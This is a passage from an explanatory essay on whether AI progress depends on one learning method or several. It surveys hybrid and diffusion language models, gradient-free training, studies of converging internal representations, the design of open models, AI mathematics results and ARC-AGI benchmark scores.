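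This is a clearer case of different mechanisms helping each other than anything OpenCog has produced, and it partly supports Goertzel's view that a mind needs several. But both kinds of layer learn by gradient descent, and they differ much less than logic and evolutionary search do. A pure transformer also tracks state better when it writes out intermediate steps.

The full-size hybrid was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after 49 per cent fewer tokens, and its loss on web text after 35 per cent fewer. On RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when the researchers adapted both models to long texts by the same method. At 4,000 tokens Olmo 3 was ahead, by 95.8 to 92.8. The long-text comparison slightly favours the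 hybrid, because the layers it replaced could attend to only the previous 4,096 tokens. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better, but would have used more compute.

To find out how the advantage changes with scale, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, with the same data and settings. They fitted a law that separates the number of weights N from the number of training tokens D:

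loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The differences between the architectures' exponents were within the margin of error. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. This 12 per cent difference means that the hybrid needs about (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or 1.8 times, fewer tokens to reduce the data term to the same value. The full projections range from 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The forecasts for large budgets are uncertain, since the margin of error at 10²² FLOPs includes no advantage, but the 7-billion-weight run did show a real saving.

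### Diffusion language models

Transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids usually generate text from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with blanks or random tokens and fills in or corrects many positions at once, over several rounds. One kind, called masked diffusion, is trained to predict tokens that have been blanked out of a passage. Diffusion language models usually contain a transformer, so they differ from ordinary language models more in how they generate text than in the network itself.

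Diffusion language models need much more compute than ordinary autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained three kinds of diffusion model with budgets of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Masked diffusion needed about 14 times as much compute as an autoregressive model. Duo, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks, needed 23 times as much, and Eso-LM needed 32 times as much. The scaling curves had similar slopes, so these ratios are roughly constant across budgets.

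Sahoo and colleagues then trained a model of each kind with 1.7 billion weights on 2.1 trillion tokens. The ordinary model did much better on questions about science and common sense. On one set of easy science questions, it scored 72.7 per cent and the best diffusion model scored 53.4. But after extra training on mathematics, Duo solved 65.8 per cent of a set of school word problems and the ordinary model solved 62.9 per cent. Duo's lead amounts to 38 of the test's 1,319 problems, which could be due to chance. Still, Duo had a much higher loss, and a model that was really handicapped in mathematics is unlikely to have matched the ordinary model's score.

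Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that the usual estimate, that masked diffusion models need 16 times as much pretraining compute as autoregressive models, is out of date. They trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion weights. With the usual way of measuring loss, they found a gap of 17.8 times. That method scores a diffusion model as if it filled in the blanks in a random order, although in practice it starts with the ones it can predict most confidently. Scoring the same models in the order they use in practice reduced the gap to 12.8 times.

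Newer designs reduced it further. Most large diffusion models now write a block of tokens at a time, filling in each block in parallel before going on to the next. Using separate parts of the network to read the finished text and to fill in the current block also helps.

| Model | Exponent | Compute needed to match the left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, one token at a time | 0.062 | 1 |
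| Masked diffusion, whole passage | 0.066 | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 0.065 | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with separate parts | 0.062 | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, with separate parts | 0.064 | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, with separate parts | 0.063 | 3.0 times |

Wang and colleagues fitted their curves to the whole loss, without subtracting E, so their exponents aren't comparable with those for the LSTM. The exponents in the table are nearly equal. If the fitted curves held that far, whole-passage diffusion, which has a slightly larger exponent, would catch up at about 10³⁷ FLOPs, far beyond any realistic training run.

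Part of the improvement comes from making diffusion more like left-to-right writing, which is what it would become if each block were one token. Still, a constant gap is a much smaller obstacle than a growing one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable AI models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a design that needs 12.8 times as much compute is less than two years behind. If diffusion had been the only known method, language models would probably have arrived a little later and cost more.

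Diffusion might do better when text is scarce. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of diffusion in models of up to 570 million weights. The kinds that use random tokens, as Duo does, improved fastest when the amount of text was the limit, and the paper suggests that they could eventually overtake left-to-right models. This is an extrapolation from small models, but it is worth testing because laboratories are using up the best human writing.

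### How much progress came from architecture

If the architecture hardly mattered, better architectures would account for little of AI's progress. A widely cited estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024 is that better methods made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. By extending their curves to the budgets of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times:

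352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from the change from LSTMs to early transformers, the 3.7 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and the 2.6 from all the other improvements included. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the change to transformers makes up 72 per cent of the total.

The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny models to budgets about 100,000 times larger or more. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930, about twice the current figure. The relative importance of the change to transformers is less uncertain than the total.

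Most later changes to the transformer gave constant savings. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern 0.093. One exception may be the mixture of experts, a network with many alternative sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant saving of 2 times, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grew with scale. It was 7 times at 10²² FLOPs in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ in the other. But the method helped all the architectures that Bae and colleagues tested about equally, lowering the loss by 0.08 or 0.09 in their transformer, Mamba and both hybrids.

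Progress has come from better data as well as better architectures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven published transformer training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of text from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from the oldest recipe to the newest had the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.7, and switching from the oldest text to the newest had the same effect as multiplying it by 12. The two gains were mostly independent, so better text helped old and new recipes by similar amounts.

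Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Many changes to the transformer were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and a small experiment can't show their value. Small models may also benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones.

These studies support a moderate version of the multiple-routes view. The choice of architecture can matter a great deal, as it did for LSTMs, and the disadvantage of a bad choice may grow with the compute budget. But since 2017 several architectures have come within a small constant factor of the best transformers, and some have overtaken them. The evidence is weaker for abilities that appear only in the largest models, because nobody has compared these architectures fairly at that scale.

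### Learning without gradient descent

The successful architectures all learn by gradient descent, predicting missing or upcoming tokens in billions or trillions of tokens of mostly human writing. Their similar results are therefore evidence that many architectures can work, but not that many learning algorithms can. A supporter of the single-algorithm view could say that gradient descent is the one algorithm and that the architectures are details.

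Experiments that only compare versions of gradient descent don't test this. Gundlach and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular version that adjusts the step size for each weight, and found nearly the same exponent for both. Adam was more stable, but it follows the same basic rule.

A few researchers have trained language models without calculating gradients. In an evolution strategy, a program makes many copies of a network with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) used this method to train a recurrent language model whose weights were all small whole numbers. Its best loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text, where a byte is roughly one letter. That is better than guessing, but modern language models achieve less than 1 bit per byte. Large populations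 of copies were essential, and a population of two did much worse.

*Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) trained a small transformer to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, using random sampling instead of gradients. After 48 hours it correctly predicted 47 per cent of the characters in unseen text, with a loss of 1.77. Its output had the layout of a play and many real words, but made no sense. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT, which uses gradient descent, trains a small transformer on Shakespeare much faster. It reaches a lower loss, about 1.47, in roughly three minutes on one powerful chip, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

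The reason is how much information each method gets from a trial. *EA4LLM* (2025), which also trains a language model by an evolutionary method, says that gradient training takes two to three times as much computation as just running the network. It presents this as a drawback, along with the extra memory that gradients need. But the extra computation gives gradient descent information about every weight, even if there are a billion, while a random trial takes one run and produces a single score.

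Evolution strategies may not count as a different algorithm from gradient descent. They average many random changes, weighted by how well each did. This average estimates the gradient, so the method resembles gradient descent with a slow and noisy way of computing the gradient. It can still be useful where gradients don't exist, for example in a network that works only with whole numbers.

A fair test of a rival learning algorithm would fit a scaling law to it, as Wang and colleagues did for diffusion. If the rival needed a constant multiple of the compute, even 1,000 times as much, about five years of growth in compute at the recent rate would cover the difference. If the multiple grew with the number of weights, as the argument about random trials suggests, the rival would fall further behind as models got larger. The human brain may already be a working example of a different learning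 algorithm, because nobody has shown that it learns by gradient descent.

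## Whether different networks arrive at the same internal representations

Two networks with the same loss may organise what they learn quite differently. If networks of very different design organised it alike, that would be evidence for the unifying-principle view.

### How to compare two networks

A representation is the list of numbers that a network assigns to an input. When a photograph of a dog passes through a vision network, each layer produces such a list, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

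The numbers in one network have no fixed relation to those in another, so comparing them directly is useless. For example, one network might place a dog at (1, 2), a cat at (2, 2) and a truck at (9, 5), while another places them at (−2, 1), (−2, 2) and (−5, 9). The second arrangement is the first turned by 90 degrees. In both, the dog is close to the cat and far from the truck. Researchers therefore ask whether two networks place the same items near each other.

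A common measure is the nearest-neighbour score. For each item, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each network, counts how many appear in both lists and divides by k. The score is the average over all items. With k = 10, an item that has 2 neighbours in common scores 0.2. Two identical arrangements score 1, and two unrelated ones score on average

k/(n − 1)

where n is the number of items. For 1,000 items and 10 neighbours, that is about 0.01.

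The same method can compare a vision network that processes photographs with a language model that processes their captions. The score is high if photographs that are close together in the vision network have captions that are close together in the language model.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same events, and a good enough model of either will recover their structure.

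Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with varied architectures, training objectives and data. Models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest similarity score was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. The researchers left open whether this gap was noise or a real difference.

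They also take it as a sign of similarity that engineers can connect a vision network to a separately trained language model with a single linear layer, and the combined system can then describe pictures and answer questions about them.

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and a bias towards simplicity narrows the choice further. They also give a mathematical argument for networks that learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't. In an idealised world, the best representation f for such a network satisfies

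f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

The left side measures how similar the representations of a and b are. P(a, b) is how often a and b occur close together, P(a)P(b) is how often they would do so by chance, and c is a constant. If dogs and leads occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is ln 50 + c, or about 3.9 + c. These frequencies are properties of the events, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on words would learn the same similarities.

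The argument requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost in either. Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in freedom of speech. Still, one of their checks on real data agreed with the argument's prediction. They built a representation of colours from how often the colours occur together in photographs, and its layout roughly matched those found in language models and in human perception.

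### Translation and molecules

If two networks share a structure, it should be possible to translate between their representations without paired examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one list of numbers. Their program, vec2vec, received a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts, so no text was represented in both sets. It learned to convert embeddings from one model's space into the other's under a few constraints. Converted embeddings had to be hard to distinguish from real ones, converting an embedding there and back had to give nearly the original, and the conversion had to preserve the similarities between texts.

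The researchers tested each translated embedding by finding the closest of 8,192 real embeddings. When the two models were built on different base networks, the closest was the correct one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. When the models shared a base network, their original embeddings usually matched without any conversion, so those pairs are a weak test of translation.

The method did much worse on medical records, where it found the right match for 1 to 60 per cent of texts when the two models had different base networks. With CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, the figure ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks with the same objective and type of data, and all the models they used were transformers. Their result is strong evidence that such models share a structure, but it doesn't show that very different designs would.

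*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, with more varied designs. Some models worked from text-like chemical formulas and others from the positions of atoms in space, yet both kinds represented small molecules in partly similar ways. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best model.

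On unfamiliar inputs, however, nearly all the models produced much the same representation, which contained little information. Two networks can therefore match because neither has learned to tell the inputs apart, so a high similarity score means little unless the networks also perform well.

### Corrections for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. For scores that compare all the similarities at once, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), the score expected by chance grows with the length of the lists. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

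To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and computed the best match again many times. They used the results to set a threshold t, which unrelated networks would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. A raw score s above the threshold then becomes

(s − t)/(1 − t)

and any lower score becomes 0. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

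The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the CKA score and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as networks improve, their representations increasingly match in which items are close neighbours, but not in the distances between items.

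*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shared structure is not only local. The study joins all the items in each network by the shortest possible tree of links, and finds that better models share more links. The trend weakens when the links must also match in length. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) finds that about 88 per cent of shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree is mostly another measure of local structure.

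Shi and colleagues also question the correction. In one family of language models, the correction turned a strong upward trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), because the chance level had grown faster than the score. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. But scaling the numbers more simply beforehand reversed the trend in one family, for both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score. Claims about convergence in overall layout are therefore unsettled, and even the better-supported claim about neighbours depends partly on technical choices.

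### Larger and less tidy data

In a set of only about 1,000 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may include any animal, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In the paper's illustration, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

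A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for a collection of that size. But identical representations would match at any level of detail, and two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the score between vision and language stayed stable. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

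Real pictures also have many possible captions. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per picture, or more pictures per caption, the score fell. They attribute this partly to a flaw in the measure, which lowers a network's score for placing two pictures of the same scene together. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also used many-to-many matches but reached a conclusion more favourable to convergence, that vision and language models share subtle distinctions of meaning that people also make.

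Researchers also dispute whether more capable language models match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, and the recent ones matched vision models less closely than the original trend predicted from their reasoning and knowledge test scores. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. With detailed, human-written captions, the correlation between a language model's exam score and its match with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

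Better captions don't close the gap, though. Herbst and colleagues found scores just above 0.3 for the match between vision and language models, against about 0.5 between models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, and the match stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Pictures and text seem to lead networks to represent the broad structure of the world in similar ways, but the evidence so far doesn't show that their representations will end up matching in detail.

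### Networks and brains

Comparisons with brains can show whether the similarity extends beyond artificial networks. Researchers show people and a network the same pictures, then test how well a weighted sum of the network's internal activations predicts activity at each point in the brain.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, and compared them with brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of scenes. During training, the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity for the largest version rose from 0.03 to 0.09, with 0.45 at the best point in the brain. Size made a small difference, as a version with 21 million weights reached 0.096 and one with 1.1 billion reached 0.107.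 The most brainlike networks were large ones that had learned from many everyday photographs, rather than satellite images or pictures of cells.

All eight were transformers, so this study doesn't show how much a different architecture would matter. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested 19 architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. They split each network's activity into separate dimensions and measured how well other networks and human brain scans could predict each one.

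Most dimensions were peculiar to one network. The few that all the networks shared were also the most brainlike. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how brainlike it was came to 0.65, or 0.40 after Chen and Bonner controlled for how much of a network's activity each dimension accounts for. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these were much less brainlike, so the similarity to the brain depends on learning as well as on the pictures.

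Language models also resemble brains to some degree. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, found a closer match for larger models. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, found that language models even match the brain activity of people looking at scenes. The explanation may be fairly simple, since *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* reports that much of the match for scenes depends on which concepts a caption contains and is already present in a language model's first layer. A list of the objects in a picture might therefore match the brain activity nearly as well.

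Networks may also stop becoming more brainlike while their abilities continue to improve. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that larger vision models trained on more data behaved more and more like people, but their match with brain recordings levelled off. If that holds generally, networks can become more humanlike in behaviour without their representations becoming more brainlike, which favours the multiple-routes view.

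### What convergence would prove

Networks may form similar representations because they model the same world, or because they learned from similar data by a similar method. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data shaped their models' representations more than architecture did. Two models with very similar architectures formed very different representations because one had learned from small molecules and the other from materials. Large language models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, which could account for much of their similarity. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want AI to be humanlike, and may steer their designs towards human representations even if others would work.

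The training method can also determine whether networks arrive at the same representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simple type of network for which most of the best solutions do not share a representation, but gradient descent on random batches of data always finds solutions that do. Shi and colleagues found a different result for a simple network that compresses and reconstructs its input. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of training runs matched in neighbours or distances, however much data they had. With a penalty on large weights, the runs matched reliably once they had enough data. The data came from the same source in every run, so the world alone did not determine whether the representations matched.

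A supporter of the single-algorithm view could therefore credit gradient descent with the convergence. The networks' similarity to brains is somewhat at odds with this, since brains may learn differently. But people choose what to photograph and write about, so the similarity could partly reflect human interests rather than the structure of the world. A better test would be to compare networks with capable systems that learn in other ways, if such systems existed.

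Similarity scores also can't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If dogs almost always appear with leads, one network might detect dogs and another leads, yet both would group the same pictures. To tell the networks apart, a researcher would have to test them on dogs without leads.

If the structure of the world does explain most of the similarity, however, Chen and Bonner's 19 architectures would be like wings and rotors, which rely on the same aerodynamics. That would support the idea of a shared principle and leave engineers many architectures to choose from, though by Shapiro's dilemma these might not count as different routes. The evidence so far suggests that networks share a small core and differ in most other respects.

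This core also covers only part of what human-level AI needs. Herbst and colleagues found that how closely a language model's representations matched those of vision models correlated with its scores on general knowledge and science questions, but not significantly with its score in school mathematics. Most of these comparisons measure which things the networks represent as alike, and reasoning requires more than that. Two programs could represent a chessboard in the same way and still use different methods to choose their moves.

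## What today's strongest AI systems are made of

The companies with the most capable AI systems publish little about how those systems are built. Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose the size or architecture of their best models. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, describes a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers but doesn't give its size. Most of the available detail comes from Chinese laboratories that let anyone download and run their models. These open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the closed ones may contain something no outsider knows about.

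### Inside the open models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a transformer with 1.6 trillion weights. The model uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 per cent, to process any one token, because its mixture-of-experts layers switch on only a few of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token.

DeepSeek also replaced ordinary attention, which needs a lot of computation and memory for long texts, with two kinds that need less. One compresses each short run of earlier tokens into a single entry and uses only the most relevant entries. The other compresses much longer runs and uses all the resulting entries. For a text of a million tokens, the model needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model, and 10 per cent as much memory for earlier tokens.

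Some Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are even less like the original transformer. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-27B, which has 48 recurrent layers and only 16 with full attention. Olmo Hybrid, which did well in controlled comparisons, has the same kind of recurrent layer in the same proportion.

All of these models still learn by gradient descent. DeepSeek first trained its larger model to predict 33 trillion tokens. It then trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement method, called GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares the reward r for each attempt with the rewards for the whole group:

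advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

Finally, DeepSeek merged the specialists into one model. The merged model writes its own answers, and training moves the probability it gives each token towards the specialists' probabilities. So DeepSeek found it useful to divide the work during training, but the finished product is a single network.

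Unlike Minsky's society of agents, the experts inside a model share one basic structure and one learning rule, and no designer gives them separate jobs. They still specialise to some extent. To run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on four modest chips, Nguyen and Trinh cut it from 512 experts in each layer to 296. The smaller model still got their best score on a set of hard visual puzzles. The experts that looked most important on programming data also differed substantially from those used most on the puzzles, though this may be partly because the researchers measured importance in two different ways.

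### Mathematics

In 2024 the best AI systems at olympiad mathematics were two specialised ones from Google DeepMind. AlphaGeometry used a language model to suggest extra points and lines for a diagram, and a rule-based program to deduce what followed from them. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and learned by reinforcement from the proofs that passed. Together they solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

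A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, a gold-medal score. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines a language model with a search for Lean proofs and a separate geometry program, also solved five. Two rather different designs thus reached the same standard that summer, although both relied on large networks trained by gradient descent.

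Language models have since begun to do research. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose a set of loops that together pass along every link exactly twice.

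In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

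A supporter of the single-algorithm view can say that a language model did the creative work in all these cases, and that the model got its ability from gradient descent. None of the ideas came from Lean, which on this view was just a tool Claude used. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, only about 45 per cent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, so the model evidently did a lot of mathematics without such code.

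A defender of composite systems can reply that the proof checker Lean was indispensable. If a language model made a mistake in one line per million, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 17 mistakes, any of which could ruin it. A checker finds each mistake and shows the model where to try again. OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches. On this view, the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis combined a language model with a checker that works by a different method, and for much of the work it also included a mathematician.

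Both descriptions are accurate, but they explain different things. The ideas came from gradient descent, while the checker explains how a very long argument could be free of errors. Even if the system is considered a composite, engineers don't have to discover another mechanism of thought, because Lean's checker is a conventional program that existed long before these models.

### The ARC Prize

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a contest based on these puzzles, people with no training can solve every puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

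The contest's founders, Knoop and Chollet, expected a composite system to win. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), they argued that deep learning was not enough and wanted to combine it with program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that reproduces the examples.

By the end of 2025 many of the best ARC-AGI solvers used something like what ARC Prize (2025) calls a "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, tests it on the examples and uses the errors to improve it. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, but each puzzle cost 38 times as much.

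Other entrants tried very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights and applies the same network to a puzzle repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to correct the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. TRM simplified an earlier model whose designer took the idea of a slow and a fast module from the brain.

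Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, simplified it again by replacing the draft and the notes with one list of numbers s. At each step, the network f computes new values from s and the puzzle x, and mixes them in:

s ← (1 − a)s + a · f(s, x)

The rate a is 1 for some numbers, which keep only the latest result, and as low as 1/49 for others. The slowest numbers still retain 54 per cent of their starting value after 30 steps. The model reads its answer only from the slower half. It scored 50.0 per cent on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, slightly better than TRM. The brain-inspired modules were therefore unnecessary, but it does seem useful to have the slow memory they provided, which keeps the answer from changing too quickly.

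Recursion may not be essential either. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small, plain transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half roughly matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with only 76,000 weights, trains on a single puzzle and looks for the shortest description of it, much as Solomonoff's method prefers short programs. It solved 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

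At the other extreme, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot uses simulated evolution to search for short programs that explain each puzzle's examples. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds each on an ordinary processor.

| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
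|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, 2025 | Tiny recursive network | 8% | Not given |
| AlexNot, 2026 | Program search without a neural network | 13% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | Mainly a small language model, retrained on each puzzle | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | Large language model | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Large language model | 38% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop, 2025 | Large language model that refines its solutions | 54% | $31 |
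| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 2026 | Open language model that tests programs | 57% | Within the contest's hardware limit |

The scores come from different sets of public and hidden puzzles, so small differences mean little. The commercial models also benefit from familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour code even though the prompt didn't include it, which suggests that its training data contained many ARC puzzles.

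Several unrelated methods made some progress on ARC-AGI-1, but most did badly on the harder puzzles, which in the flight analogy are more like reaching orbit. The gap may be closing, though. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, has since scored 36 per cent on an ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.5 per cent, which they present as evidence that neural and symbolic methods do better together. The evidence is weak, because Nguyen and Trinh ran the released NVARC model by itself and got an average of 29.0 per cent, and they found that repeated runs of such models typically vary by about 2 points.

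Program checking helped Nguyen and Trinh's own reasoning models more. They had Qwen3.8-27B write a Python program after each answer and test it on the examples. Together with better scheduling and some further training, this raised the model's score from 27 to 44 per cent. Most of the gain came from changing how they ran the model rather than from the training.

In the ARC-AGI-2 contest that ended in late 2026, four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the main prize. Yi-Chia Chen's offline system won with 91.25 per cent, up from NVARC's 24 per cent a year earlier. The leading solvers are now hard to assign to one approach. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), they increasingly resemble pipelines that combine artificial training puzzles, retraining on each task, search and several models.

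The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the games came out in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that solved the cycle double cover conjecture, had reached only 8 per cent by July, so its ability in mathematics didn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

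In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the contest's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote logical rules describing how each game worked, in a shorthand it had made up.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

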